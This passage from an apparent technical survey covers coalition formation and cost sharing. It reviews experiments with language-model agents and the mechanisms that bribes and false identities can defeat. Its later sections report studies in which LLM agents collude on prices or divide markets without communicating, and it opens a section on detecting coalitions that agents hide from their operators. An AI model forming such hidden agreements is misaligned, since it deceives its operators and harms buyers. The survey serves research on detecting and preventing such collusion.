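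Raja and Grammatico (2020), in *Payoff distribution in robust coalitional games on time-varying networks*, keep this requirement. They argue that the grand coalition's value becomes certain once its members sign a contract, while the values of groups that never form remain estimates. They generalise the bargaining rule so that an agent can use other kinds of correction, and they add a second rule:

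x_i(k+1) = (1 − α)x_i(k) + αT_i[Σ_j w_ij(k) x_j(k)]

Here w_ij(k) is the weight on agent j's proposal, and α sets how far agent i moves from its old proposal. T_i can shift the weighted average to the nearest split in the current core, or twice as far in the same direction. With six agents, each agent needs estimates for all 63 groups under this rule, but only for the 32 groups it belongs to under the bargaining rule.

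Raja and Grammatico prove that both rules converge from any starting proposals to a single split in the robust core. They assume that the estimates come from a finite list and that each estimate on the list appears at least once in every block of Q rounds. Their example draws estimates at random, which doesn't strictly guarantee the second condition, because an estimate can be absent for longer than any fixed number of rounds.

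In that example, three firms share a contract worth 8, and each initially claims all of it. One pair could earn up to 5 without the third firm, and the other two pairs up to 4. The first rule led to a split of (2.33, 2.83, 2.83) and the second to (2.4, 3, 2.6), both in the robust core. Raja and Grammatico also simulated 100 negotiations among six households that pooled their batteries. The second rule converged faster when agents moved twice as far and α was large, but neither theorem gives the number of rounds agents will need.

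Under the second rule, an agent may have to make a proposal it would not accept. Raja and Grammatico suggest that a central authority may need to reward agents for following the procedure, which weakens the case for doing without a coordinator.

The proofs assume that the set of agents stays the same. Since the proposals converge from any starting point, the agents can restart the process when someone joins or leaves. If C leaves, for example, A and B have to split a cost of only 8, and any split in which neither pays more than 6 is in the core. But if membership changes too often, the agents may never finish negotiating.

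### Controllers that regroup

Engineers apply similar methods in coalitional control, where separate controllers each run part of a larger system and decide when to act together. *Coalitional control for self-organizing agents* (Fele, Debada and colleagues, 2018) simulates a power grid with five areas. Each controller tries to keep the grid's frequency steady and limit unwanted power transfers to other areas, and repeatedly predicts its costs over the next five seconds.

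The controllers regroup as follows:

1. Two neighbouring coalitions predict what they would pay separately and together. The prediction for a coalition of two or more includes a cooperation cost proportional to the square of its size.
2. They merge if acting together is cheaper, and they start by sharing the cost equally.
3. The coalition checks randomly chosen subgroups. If a subgroup pays e more than it would alone, its members divide a refund of e equally, and the other members pay for it in equal parts.
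4. If two parts of the coalition could operate more cheaply apart, they split. A merger needs both sides' agreement, but either side can leave on its own.

Suppose T = 11 and A, B and C pay (5, 4, 2). A and B pay 9 in total but could buy without C for 8, so each gets back ½ and C pays 1 more. The new split, (4.5, 3.5, 3), is in the core. Fele and colleagues show that if the core is not empty, such a refund never moves the payments further from it.

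They claim a similar result for the least core when the core is empty, but the expensive round at T = 12.5 is a counterexample. In that round, the least core contains only the equal split. Refunding A and B their joint overcharge of ⅓ changes the split to (4, 4, 4½), which is outside the least core. The result would hold if groups could demand only the part of their overcharge that exceeds the least-core amount, but then some groups would still have a reason to leave.

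The predictions also ignore the influence of areas outside the coalition, so a merger that looks profitable can raise the total cost of running the grid. Fele and colleagues prove that a high enough cooperation cost prevents this if merging doesn't increase the prediction error, so the cooperation cost acts as a safety margin against bad forecasts. The controllers must also wait a minimum time between regroupings, because switching too quickly could destabilise the grid.

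Refunds made cooperation worthwhile for every area in a test where all five had to stay together. The table gives their accumulated control costs, excluding cooperation costs.

| Area | Acting alone | Together, no refunds | Together, with refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.433 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.268 | 0.329 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.101 | 0.110 |

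Full cooperation lowered the total cost by about 17 per cent, but without refunds Area 1 paid more than it would have alone. Calculating the Shapley values required evaluating all 32 possible subgroups at each step, but checking ten random subgroups gave every area a cost within 0.006 of its Shapley value.

Fele and colleagues then let the controllers regroup freely in 200 simulations. With a fairly high cooperation cost, the average coalition had only 1.2 members. The index of frequency deviations still improved by about 18 per cent compared with no cooperation, and the index of power transfers by 31 per cent. When some areas could not generate enough power for themselves, frequency deviations again improved by about 18 per cent, but the transfer index worsened by 5 per cent. Some areas paid more than they would have alone once cooperation costs became significant, and refunds reduced this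 problem but did not always remove it.

### When costs change faster than agents learn

A coordinator that estimates changing costs has to decide how many past bills to use. Suppose a pair's bill drifts by d per round, and bills typically vary by about 1 around the trend. The average of the last w bills has a typical error of 1/√w from this noise and lags behind the trend by about dw/2. The sum of these two errors is smallest when w is about d^(−2/3), which leaves a total error of about 1.5 × d^(1/3).

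At T = 11, each pair saves ⅔ by accepting the equal split. A coordinator can typically tell from the last five bills whether this saving has disappeared, as long as costs drift by no more than about 0.09 per round. At T = 11.75, the saving is only ⅙, a quarter as large. The coordinator then needs about 81 bills and can handle a drift of only about 0.0014 per round, one sixty-fourth of the earlier limit.

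Averaging all past bills, as in the second process of *Dynamic Coalitional TU Games*, makes the delay worse. Suppose T stays at 11, but after 100 rounds the price for A and B as a pair drops from 8 to 7. Together they pay 7⅓ under the equal split, so they can immediately save ⅓ by leaving. A stable split still exists, because C can pay ⅓ more. But the pair's average bill over all rounds stays above 7⅓ for another 200 rounds, and until then the coordinator can't tell that A and B want to leave. With a five-round average and no noise, the coordinator would see the problem after four rounds.

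## Experiments with language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far follow rules that a designer can write down and analyse. Agents built on neural networks follow no such rules, so researchers have to run them to find out which coalitions they form. These agents can learn in two ways. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network after many rounds of play so that choices that earned more become more likely. Within a conversation, the network stays fixed, and the agent's behaviour changes only because its text input includes earlier bills, offers and refusals. The language-model experiments below all involve the second kind.

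### Training agents to negotiate

*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment in which five agents each had a weight of about 6. Any team whose weights added up to at least 15 could earn a fixed reward. In each turn, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and how to split the reward. If every member accepted, the game ended, and agents outside the team got nothing.

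After the agents had trained for 500,000 games, Bachrach and colleagues compared them with simple bots that took one agent's place. A bot that aimed for shares proportional to weight earned 17.8 per cent of the reward on average, and one that used Shapley values earned 18.5 per cent. The reported average for the trained agents is 20.3 per cent, which must be slightly too high, because five agents sharing one reward cannot average more than 20 per cent.

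The trained agents' shares were close to their Shapley values, but more equal than those values when some agents were much stronger than others. Telling the agents their Shapley values did not remove this difference. The agreements were not stable in the sense of the core, which is almost always empty in this game. Nearly any three agents can win, so the two left out could offer one of the winners a better deal. The agreements held only because the first accepted proposal ended the game.

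### A coalition game for language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let language models choose their own groups. They used six agents, two each from 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents answered questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, and each had a score between 0 and 1 for each skill. A coalition S with |S| members has the value

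v(S) = q(S) − 0.15 · |S|^1.3

where q(S) takes the best score in the group for each skill and averages the three. The second term is a coordination cost, which is 0.15 for one agent, 0.37 for two and 0.63 for three. Each member receives an equal share of v(S), so this is a hedonic game. Unlike the savings used so far, v(S) is not zero for an agent on its own.

In each episode, the agents formed groups to answer one question. One agent could move per round, and the episode ended when no agent chose to move or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes for each of six methods. Their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, prompts an agent to list the members' skills, look for complementary strengths, estimate performance, consider coordination costs and then state a preference. Chain of thought only prompts the model to reason step by step.

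| Method | Nash stable episodes | Consistency | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Standard prompt | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Greedy choice of group | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Chain of thought | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority vote over several chains | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Consistency is how often an agent gives the same answer when asked to compare the same two coalitions again. With Coalition-of-Thought, the stability rate fell from 82.3 per cent for four agents to 57.2 per cent for ten.

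### Why nobody should have joined

The value formula does not support these coalitions. In the paper's worked example, the first two of three agents get 0.10 each as a pair, and all three get 0.02 each as a group. The example omits what the agents would get alone, which is 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34, so under the formula none of them should join a coalition.

The six agents in the experiment also do best alone. Based on their published skill scores, each gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, while no pair gives its members more than 0.19, and larger groups give them even less. The only Nash stable partition therefore leaves all six agents alone.

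The coordination cost is only part of the reason. Even without it, the best pair would have a value of 0.75, or 0.375 for each member, while every agent would get at least 0.66 alone. The formula divides a quality score among the members as if it were money, so two equally good agents would gain from pairing only if their joint score were more than double what each scores alone. In the data-pooling models described earlier, by contrast, every member gets the full benefit of a more accurate shared model.

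According to the appendices, the six agents formed 2.8 coalitions on average, with 2.1 members each. At most 36 per cent of the episodes can therefore have ended in the stable outcome, in which each agent is alone and there are six coalitions. If a fraction f of the episodes ended that way and every other episode ended with at least one coalition, the average is at least 6f + (1 − f), which exceeds 2.8 when f is above 0.36. Guo and colleagues count 73.2 per cent of the episodes as Nash stable, so at least half of these were not stable under their formula.

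The discrepancy arises because the researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, without calculating what a move would earn. The prompt listed the skill scores but not the cost formula. In one episode that the paper presents as a success, a GPT-4 agent stopped working alone and joined two others because their skills complemented its own. Under the cost formula, its payoff fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

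The percentages therefore measure how often agents stop asking to move. An operator who wants groups to settle may find this useful, but they don't show that the agents recognised a good deal. The accuracy results don't depend on the formula. Mixed groups scored 0.81, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 when all six agents used the same model. However, the experiment never had every agent answer alone, so it can't show whether forming coalitions improved accuracy.

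### Error margins and consistency

An agent with an error margin of ε reliably picks the better of two coalitions when their payoffs differ by more than ε. Guo and colleagues prove that a Nash stable partition exists if the agents' error margin is less than half the smallest difference between the payoffs being compared. The reported smallest difference is 0.08, so the theorem applies only to margins below 0.04. The estimated margins are all larger, at 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3.

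The true limit is even lower. The first GPT-4 agent would get 0.182 with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 with one of the Claude agents, a difference of only 0.003. The theorem also assumes that any move that benefits the agent making it raises the total value. This assumption fails when a Claude agent leaves a Llama agent to join a GPT-4 agent that was alone. The Claude agent's payoff rises from 0.18 to 0.19, but the three agents' total falls from 0.93 to 0.90.

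Yet the choice between working alone and joining a group should have been easy, because every agent does better alone by at least 0.33, well above all the estimated margins. The margins therefore can't describe how the agents chose in the episodes. The standard for estimating them was also lenient. Each margin is the payoff difference at which agents picked the worse coalition less than half the time, which random guessing almost achieves.

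Since the first theorem doesn't apply, the paper relies on a second one, which bounds the probability of a stable outcome:

Pr(Nash stable) ≥ p^K · q^(M−K) · γ

Here M is the number of decisions, and K is the number of those that are close. The agents' consistency is p on close decisions and q on easy ones. The last factor, γ, is the probability that consistent agents reach a stable partition. With 5 close and 10 easy decisions, the bound is 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 35 per cent.

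The observed 73.2 per cent is above this bound, but the test is weak. The value of 0.90 for γ comes from the same episodes used to test the bound. The paper's formula guarantees a γ of only 0.38, which lowers the bound to about 14 per cent. Correcting the smallest payoff difference to 0.003 lowers it to less than 1 per cent.

Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than choosing well. But perfectly consistent agents can still move between coalitions forever. In an example from their appendix, as in the skill game described earlier, a weak agent always joins a strong one and the strong one always leaves. Across the five methods with preference data, stability rises almost in line with consistency. However, consistency is almost perfectly correlated with how well the agents' preferences match the formula, so we can't tell from these data which of the two explains the stability.

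It is also somewhat unclear which experiment produced the headline figures. *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo's doctoral thesis (2026), reports the same 73.2, 58.4 and 41.8 per cent for a test suite of games with 4, 8 and 16 agents, whereas the paper attributes them to six agents. The thesis also gives a different bound, 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents, ε is the chance that an agent chooses wrongly and η covers cases that require looking further ahead. The thesis estimates ε at 0.157 for GPT-4, which makes the bound negative for seven or more agents.

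### Dividing credit for joint work

Language models can also negotiate payments. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an escape room where one agent must pull a lever at a cost of 1 so that another can leave and earn 10. Without a payment, the first agent has no reason to help. If the second agent pays it 5.5, both end up with 4.5, which is each agent's Shapley value.

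In their workflow, agents first announce their plans. Each then considers whether its plan helps or harms the others and asks for or offers a payment. After the task, the agents estimate their contributions and negotiate a final division. Hua and colleagues report that this led to cooperation in the escape room, where ordinary negotiation failed to settle the rewards. They also report better cooperation in a multi-step battle game and a simulated software company.

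The printed formula for the final division does not give the Shapley value. It averages over all the groups an agent might join, but each time it uses the amount the agent adds to the full group. Suppose A, B and C have a joint bill of T = 11, so all three save 7 and any two save 4. Each agent adds 3 to the full group, so each would claim 3 instead of its Shapley value of 2⅓. The claims would total 9, which is 2 more than the group saves, and the agents would have to settle the difference in the final negotiation.

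Even this simpler number is hard to estimate, because the agents have seen only what the full team earned and must guess what it would have earned without one member. The workflow also assumes that everyone stays in one team, so an agreement can look fair to all the agents even when two of them would gain by leaving together.

### Paying into a shared pool

Public-goods games test whether agents will pay for something that others can use for free. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play such a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. It then chose how many tokens to put into the group's pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the members divided it equally. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other.

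In a group of seven, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it earns more by keeping its tokens. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. Both figures include a separate allowance of 20 for rewards and punishments. In the table, which shows some of the results, free riders are agents that contribute 5 tokens or fewer.

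| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

People contributed 18.3 tokens in the earlier experiment on which the game was based. The last five rows are reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models cooperate less than traditional ones. The averages support this for the models they tested, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer.

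It also earned less, even though contributions of 12.6 tokens should have raised earnings to about 47.5. Punishments, which each cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, probably account for most of the 10.5-token shortfall. Contributions alone are therefore a poor measure of how well a coalition works, since members can waste the gains on enforcement.

The prompts deliberately gave the agents no goal, so the results show what the models do by default. Agents told to minimise their own bills may behave differently. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents with arbitrary team names divided ten points between a teammate and an outsider. In one version, they could also keep points for themselves, and this option had a larger effect than any other factor in the study. Experiments in which agents divide only other agents' money may therefore be a poor guide to how they share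 their own costs.

These results also go out of date quickly. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies, includes a comparison in which early GPT models were on average more cooperative than people in public-goods and other repeated games. The newer models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment ranged from contributing about as much as people to mostly free-riding, and they too are now well behind the most capable models.

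### Bidding for a shared resource

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that bid for shares of a resource. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium, and each receives half the resource and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still receives half but gains 0.9.

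Yao and colleagues tested Gemini Pro agents with different prompts. Agents told to maximise their gain in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total gain over several rounds changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. In a third prompt, the researchers explained that lower bids would help everyone and recommended bidding low, matching low bids and punishing high ones. With this prompt, two agents came close to the largest possible joint gain in three runs of ten rounds.

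The last result shows that the agents can carry out a cooperative strategy, but it is weak evidence that they would find one unaided. The low bids are also unstable, because an agent that expects the other to bid 0.1 can bid about 0.35 and gain 1.2 in that round. Yao and colleagues' model of the agents' reasoning reflects this, with agents giving less weight to the others' gains as the last round approaches and much less when someone bids high. With more than two agents, cooperation failed if they could see only the total of the bids. When cooperation succeeds, the agents' extra gain comes from whoever collects the bids, who receives 0.2 instead of 1 in the two-agent example.

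### Which convergence results apply

The potential-function argument from earlier sections gives the most useful guarantee for agents that learn within a conversation, because it doesn't depend on how they reason. The guarantee applies to a Shapley split if the platform checks that each move lowers the mover's actual payment, and if agents never miss an improving move. Guo and colleagues let one agent move at a time but accepted the agents' stated preferences without checking the payoffs.

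In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), 18 agents choose between two routes in each of 40 rounds. Each route costs an agent 210 plus 10 for every agent that uses it. If ten agents choose one route and eight the other, each of the ten pays 310 and could pay 300 by switching alone. If all ten switch at once, everyone pays 390. Agents that move one at a time, and only when they gain, would settle with nine on each route, but this outcome is not guaranteed when agents move simultaneously.

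To reach the core, Hamed and Shamma's Coalition Proposal algorithm requires that every possible group have some chance of being proposed and that the agents be able to continue for as long as necessary. Guo and colleagues stopped after 30 rounds and set the models to give their most likely answer, so an agent may keep repeating an offer that fails. A designer could let ordinary software run the algorithm and use the language model only to estimate what each group would save, but the agents could then settle on an unstable split if the estimates were wrong.

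The bounds on Nash regret hold for particular update rules, which a language model reading its own history does not follow. The model may also lack the necessary data. In experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, each agent saw only the last five rounds of its own history, and the other agents' identifiers changed every round, so it could not learn which partners were reliable.

Bachrach and colleagues note that when several agents train at the same time, they may cycle through strategies and never reach a Nash equilibrium. Known convergence results mostly cover two players with directly opposed interests, while agents that share costs can all gain or all lose. Bachrach and colleagues tested the agents after learning had stopped, on games drawn from the same distribution as the training games, so their results do not show how the agents would respond to a new pattern of costs.

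A coordinator that estimates costs from observed bills can use the sampling guarantees from earlier sections with either kind of agent, as long as the distribution of each coalition's bills doesn't change. If the agents get better or worse at working together as they learn, their bills will change over time, and the coordinator will face the same trade-off between noisy and outdated estimates as when a supplier changes its prices.

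## Secret agreements against the party that sets the bill

So far the operator has mainly had trouble finding out what each coalition costs. It may also need to know what a service is worth to each agent, so that it doesn't pay for something the agents barely need. If it asks the agents, their answers determine who gets the service and what each pays, so they can gain by agreeing on their answers beforehand. A group of agents that coordinates without the operator or developer knowing is a hidden coalition.

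Suppose a service costs 9 no matter how many agents use it. It is worth 5 to A, 4 to B and 2 to C. Their values add up to 11, so buying it for all three creates a surplus of 2. The operator knows the cost but not the values.

### Equal shares with drop-outs

Under one simple rule, the operator splits the bill equally and removes any agent whose claimed value is below its share, then splits the bill again among the rest. Here the share starts at 3, and C drops out. The share rises to 4.5, so B drops out. A will not pay 9 alone, so nobody gets the service.

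A rule is strategyproof if no single agent can gain by misreporting its value. It is group strategyproof if no group can misreport together so that at least one member gains and none loses. *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (2017) also defines a weaker version, under which no group can misreport together so that every member gains.

Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, prove that the drop-out procedure is group strategyproof whenever an agent's share never rises as more agents join. To see why, compare the group that gets the service after the lies with the group that would get it under honest reports:

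- If the lies only remove agents, nobody's share falls, so nobody gains.
- If the lies bring in agents that would otherwise drop out, consider the one that would drop out first. It would refuse its share even with all the others still in, and its share is no lower now. It therefore pays more than the service is worth to it. Only a lie could have kept it in, so it belongs to the coalition, and it loses.

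Moulin and Shenker also state a converse, that a rule must give agents the same gains as some drop-out rule of this kind if it is group strategyproof, always covers the bill exactly, never pays agents, never charges them more than they claim, and lets any agent secure the service with a high enough claim. *Approximately Efficient Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* calls these drop-out rules Moulin mechanisms and notes that almost all known group strategyproof cost-sharing rules are of this type.

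The theorem assumes that the game is convex. Under congestion, where an agent adds more to the bill when it joins a larger group, essentially the only remaining rules put the agents in a fixed order and charge each one the cost it adds to the group before it, so identical agents pay different amounts.

### A side payment that harms nobody

For all three agents to get the service, C has to claim at least 3, and it then pays 3 for something worth 2. Under group strategyproofness, C's loss of 1 is considered enough to stop the lie. But A can secretly pay C 1.5 to claim 3. A then gains 5 − 3 − 1.5 = 0.5, B gains 1 and C gains 0.5. The operator still recovers its 9, and the agents get the whole surplus of 2, which they would have missed by reporting honestly.

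A bribe can work by covering a very small loss. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, describe a hundred agents that share a cost of 100. The first values the service at 0.99, the next 98 value it at 1, and the last values it at 100. If all report honestly, everyone but the last agent drops out, and the last agent pays the full 100 and gains nothing. If the first agent reports a value of 1, all hundred get the service for 1 each. The first agent then loses 0.01 and the last gains 99, so the last can easily compensate the first.

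### What the pivotal rule loses

The operator could instead use the pivotal, or Clarke, rule. The operator would buy the service whenever the claims add up to at least 9, and charge each agent only the part of the bill that the others' claims don't cover. A pays 9 − 6 = 3, B pays 9 − 7 = 2 and C pays nothing. An agent's claim affects whether the operator buys, but not the price the agent pays, so no agent gains by lying alone.

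| Rule and claims | Payments of A, B, C | Operator collects | Gains of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, honest | no service | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Equal shares, A pays C 1.5 to claim 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Pivotal, honest | 3, 2, 0 | 5 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Pivotal, A and B both claim 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5, 4, 2 |

When A and B both claim 9, every agent has someone else whose claim covers the whole bill, so nobody pays and the operator loses 9 instead of 4. A and B are both strictly better off, so the rule fails even the weaker version of group strategyproofness.

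A and B hardly need to trust each other. If A alone claims 9, it still pays 3, while B's payment falls from 2 to 0. Moulin and Shenker prove that an agent that already gets the service can always raise its claim without changing its own payment or hurting anyone else. Agents that would not get the service by reporting honestly do take a risk. Suppose the service were worth only 2 to each of the three agents, so that the operator would not buy it if all reported honestly. A and B could still get it free by both claiming 9, and the operator would spend 9 on something worth 6 in total. But if B reported honestly after all, A would pay 5 for something worth 2 to it.

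An operator cannot avoid this weakness by choosing another efficient rule. Moulin and Shenker show that any strategyproof rule that always maximises the surplus, never pays agents and never charges them more than the value they report must give agents the same gains as this one. Agents' payments under this rule also may not cover the bill, even when reports are honest.

When three agents report honestly and the bill is 9, the pivotal rule's largest deficit is 9. The largest surplus lost under equal shares is just under 7.5, when the agents' values are slightly below 9, 4.5 and 3 and all of them drop out. With ten agents, the largest deficit is still 9, but the largest lost surplus rises to about 17.4. Among drop-out rules whose shares never rise as agents join, none has a smaller worst loss than the Shapley value, which here is the equal split. The agents gain what the operator loses in a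 deficit, but nobody receives the lost surplus.

### Rules that withstand bribes

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, calls a rule bribe-proof if it is strategyproof and no agent can pay one other agent to misreport so that both gain. This is a weak requirement, but almost no rules satisfy it. If there are finitely many outcomes and agents' possible values vary without gaps, one agent's report can never affect another agent's payoff under a bribe-proof rule. If agents can also rank the complete outcomes in enough different ways, the rule must ignore their reports. These results hold even if transaction costs consume most of the bribe.

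Some useful rules give agents no reason to bribe each other. In one of Schummer's examples, an agent may switch on a noisy air conditioner if it pays its neighbour 1, exactly the cost of the noise to the neighbour. The neighbour is equally well off either way, so it has no reason to bribe anyone. Splitting a fixed bill equally does not leave agents indifferent in this way, because A pays less when C joins.

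Goldberg and Hartline allow larger coalitions, whose members can all lie and pay one another. They prove that honesty maximises every coalition's total gain only if the operator uses posted prices, meaning that it sets prices before seeing any reports and each agent can accept or refuse. This is true even if the rule has to resist only coalitions of two.

In the example, the operator could offer the service to each agent for 3. A and B would accept and C would refuse, so the operator would collect 6 and be 3 short. A would have no reason to bribe C, because A's price and service would not depend on C's answer. No single price covers the bill, since the most the operator can collect is 8, at a price of 4. Separate prices of 4, 3 and 2 would raise 9, but choosing them requires knowing roughly how much each agent values the service. The operator also cannot promise to buy only if all three accept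 at 3, because A could then pay C to accept, as before.

Goldberg and Hartline show how much profit or surplus posted prices can lose in two simple sales problems. When a seller can make copies for free and buyers' values may lie anywhere between 1 and h, no posted-price rule can guarantee an expected profit above 1/ln h of what the best single price would earn. For values between 1 and 100, that is about 22 per cent. When supply is limited, posted prices cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the largest possible surplus. For example, if a seller with one item and three buyers wants to guarantee at least half of that surplus, each buyer must get the item at least half the time when no one else wants it. Under posted prices, a buyer's chance cannot depend on the others' reports, so when all three want the item, the seller would have to supply 1.5 items on average but has only one.

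They recover some of this loss by accepting a small risk of successful collusion. Their profit-maximising auction counts the agents willing to pay each possible price and rounds each count down to a point on a randomly placed grid. A small coalition can rarely change the rounded count. If each grid point is double the last and 1,000 agents would pay a given price, a pair has at most about a 0.6 per cent chance of being able to change the rounded count. With ten such agents, the bound is 58 per cent, so the method offers little protection in small groups. The rounding also lowers the profit guarantee to less than half of what the best single price would earn. A related auction for limited supply guarantees only 1/32 of the largest possible surplus on average. Neither auction is designed to cover a fixed bill.

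### What the partners know about each other

Schummer assumes that the two agents trust each other and know each other's values. If A doesn't know what the service is worth to C, its offer of 1.5 gives C a reason to lie to A. C might value the service at 3 and be willing to report that without a bribe, but it can tell A that its value is 2 and collect the bribe.

Schummer discusses work by Crémer (1996) on pairs that face this problem when only two outcomes are possible. Some rules in the same family as the pivotal rule resist any agreement between two agents that gives both a reason to be honest with each other. None resists every agreement among three agents, although two of the three can cheat on such an agreement.

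*Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* shows that simple bribes can produce collusion and inefficient outcomes even when bidders do not know each other's values, in auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A bribe to stay out of the auction is fairly easy to enforce, because the briber can often check whether the other bidder took part.

An auctioneer can also use what bidders don't know about one another. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* shows that in some settings this recovers all the revenue the auctioneer would have lost to collusion. Chen and Micali (2012) propose a mechanism for selling a single good in limited supply, which they say stays efficient even if coalitions coordinate perfectly and exchange money. These results are for auctions, where the seller does not have to divide a fixed bill.

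### False identities and hidden skills

An agent may not need a partner to avoid paying. Under the pivotal rule, A can register twice and claim 9 under each identity. Either claim covers the bill without the other, so A pays nothing.

Several agents can also pose as one. Suppose all three agents value the service at 5 or more, so that each pays 3 under equal shares. If B and C use the service through one account, the operator sees two agents and charges each 4.5. B and C now pay 4.5 between them instead of 6, and A pays 4.5 instead of 3. The operator still recovers the full cost of 9, so only A loses.

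Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005), in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, study both tricks in a model where a coalition's value depends on its members' skills. Agents can hide skills but cannot invent them, because the work would expose the lie. Scaled to a joint saving of 6, their examples work as follows:

- **Splitting.** The saving requires three skills. One agent has one of them and another has the other two. The Shapley value gives each agent 3. If the second agent poses as two agents with one skill each, every identity gets 2, so it receives 4.
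- **Merging.** The saving requires skill a and either b or c, and three agents have one skill each. The Shapley value gives them 4, 1 and 1. If the holders of b and c pose as one agent, they get 3 together instead of 2.
- **Hiding.** To prevent splitting and merging, the operator divides the saving among skills and not among agents. An agent that has both b and c then gets 2, but it gets 3 if it hides c.

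Yokoo and colleagues prove that no rule can prevent false identities if it also distributes the whole saving and gives equal shares to agents that contribute equally. Their alternative, the anonymity-proof core, drops the requirement of equal shares. For each possible set of reported skills, the operator chooses how to divide the saving among those skills. Each division must be in the core when skills are treated as the players, and no agent may gain by hiding a skill. In the splitting example, the operator can give each skill 2, so the agent with two skills gets 4 without using a false name. In the other examples, the holder of skill a gets the whole 6, so the others cannot gain by merging or hiding.

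This approach also resists side payments, because no group can raise its members' combined share by splitting, merging or hiding skills. Schummer's result does not apply because the approach allows fewer kinds of lies. The operator has to know what every combination of skills is worth.

The agents always receive exactly the saving, so the operator doesn't lose revenue. But a suitable division may not exist, because the anonymity-proof core can be empty even when every set of skills has a non-empty core. A relaxed version always exists, but some groups may then gain by leaving. Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues point out in *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environment* that storing a solution takes space exponential in the number of skills. With 20 skills, the operator would need a division for more than a million sets.

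Yokoo and colleagues prove that deciding whether false names would help an agent under the Shapley value is NP-complete. Agents may therefore be unable to work out how to cheat in large cases, but small cases like the ones above are easy.

### Agreements without messages

Experiments on whether learning agents reach such arrangements without exchanging messages mostly use auctions and price-setting games, not cost-sharing rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) tested bidders that used Q-learning, which estimates from experience what each action will earn. The bidders gradually settled on bids far below the competitive level in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but reached the ordinary equilibrium in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display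 Advertising Auctions* (2023), telling bidders the winning bid after each auction can make first-price auctions more competitive again.

The learning algorithm matters too. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) considers agents that learn to do about as well as their best fixed bid in hindsight. Earlier work found that the auctioneer earns less from such agents than from honest bids, even in second-price auctions. If the agents can also pay one another, the auctioneer's revenue may fall to zero. The 2024 paper is the closest of these studies to the bribe between A and C, but its agents have an explicit way to make payments.

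Language-model agents also kept prices above the competitive level in the pricing game of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language-model firms with memory divided markets between them without direct communication. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), optimising the agents' prompts for profit made their pricing more stable, and the behaviour carried over to new markets. Differences between agents can weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a patient agent paired with one instructed to maximise only immediate profit settled at a price of $1.65, below the collusive benchmark of $1.80.

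High prices alone don't prove that agents are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would respond if one of them undercut another. In a cartel, the undercut seller must lower its own price enough to make undercutting unprofitable. An observer who sees only steady high prices cannot tell whether that would happen.

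## Detecting coalitions hidden from developers and operators

An outside observer may see only prices, but an operator can also read its agents' messages, check their choices and, with some models, examine their internal states. Researchers have tested detectors that use each of these kinds of evidence, mostly on agents they had told to collude.

### What a coalition can hide

A coalition can hide who belongs to it, what its members pay one another, or what it is for. An operator may know that agents A and B work together but not that A pays B, or may see the payment without knowing what A gets in return.

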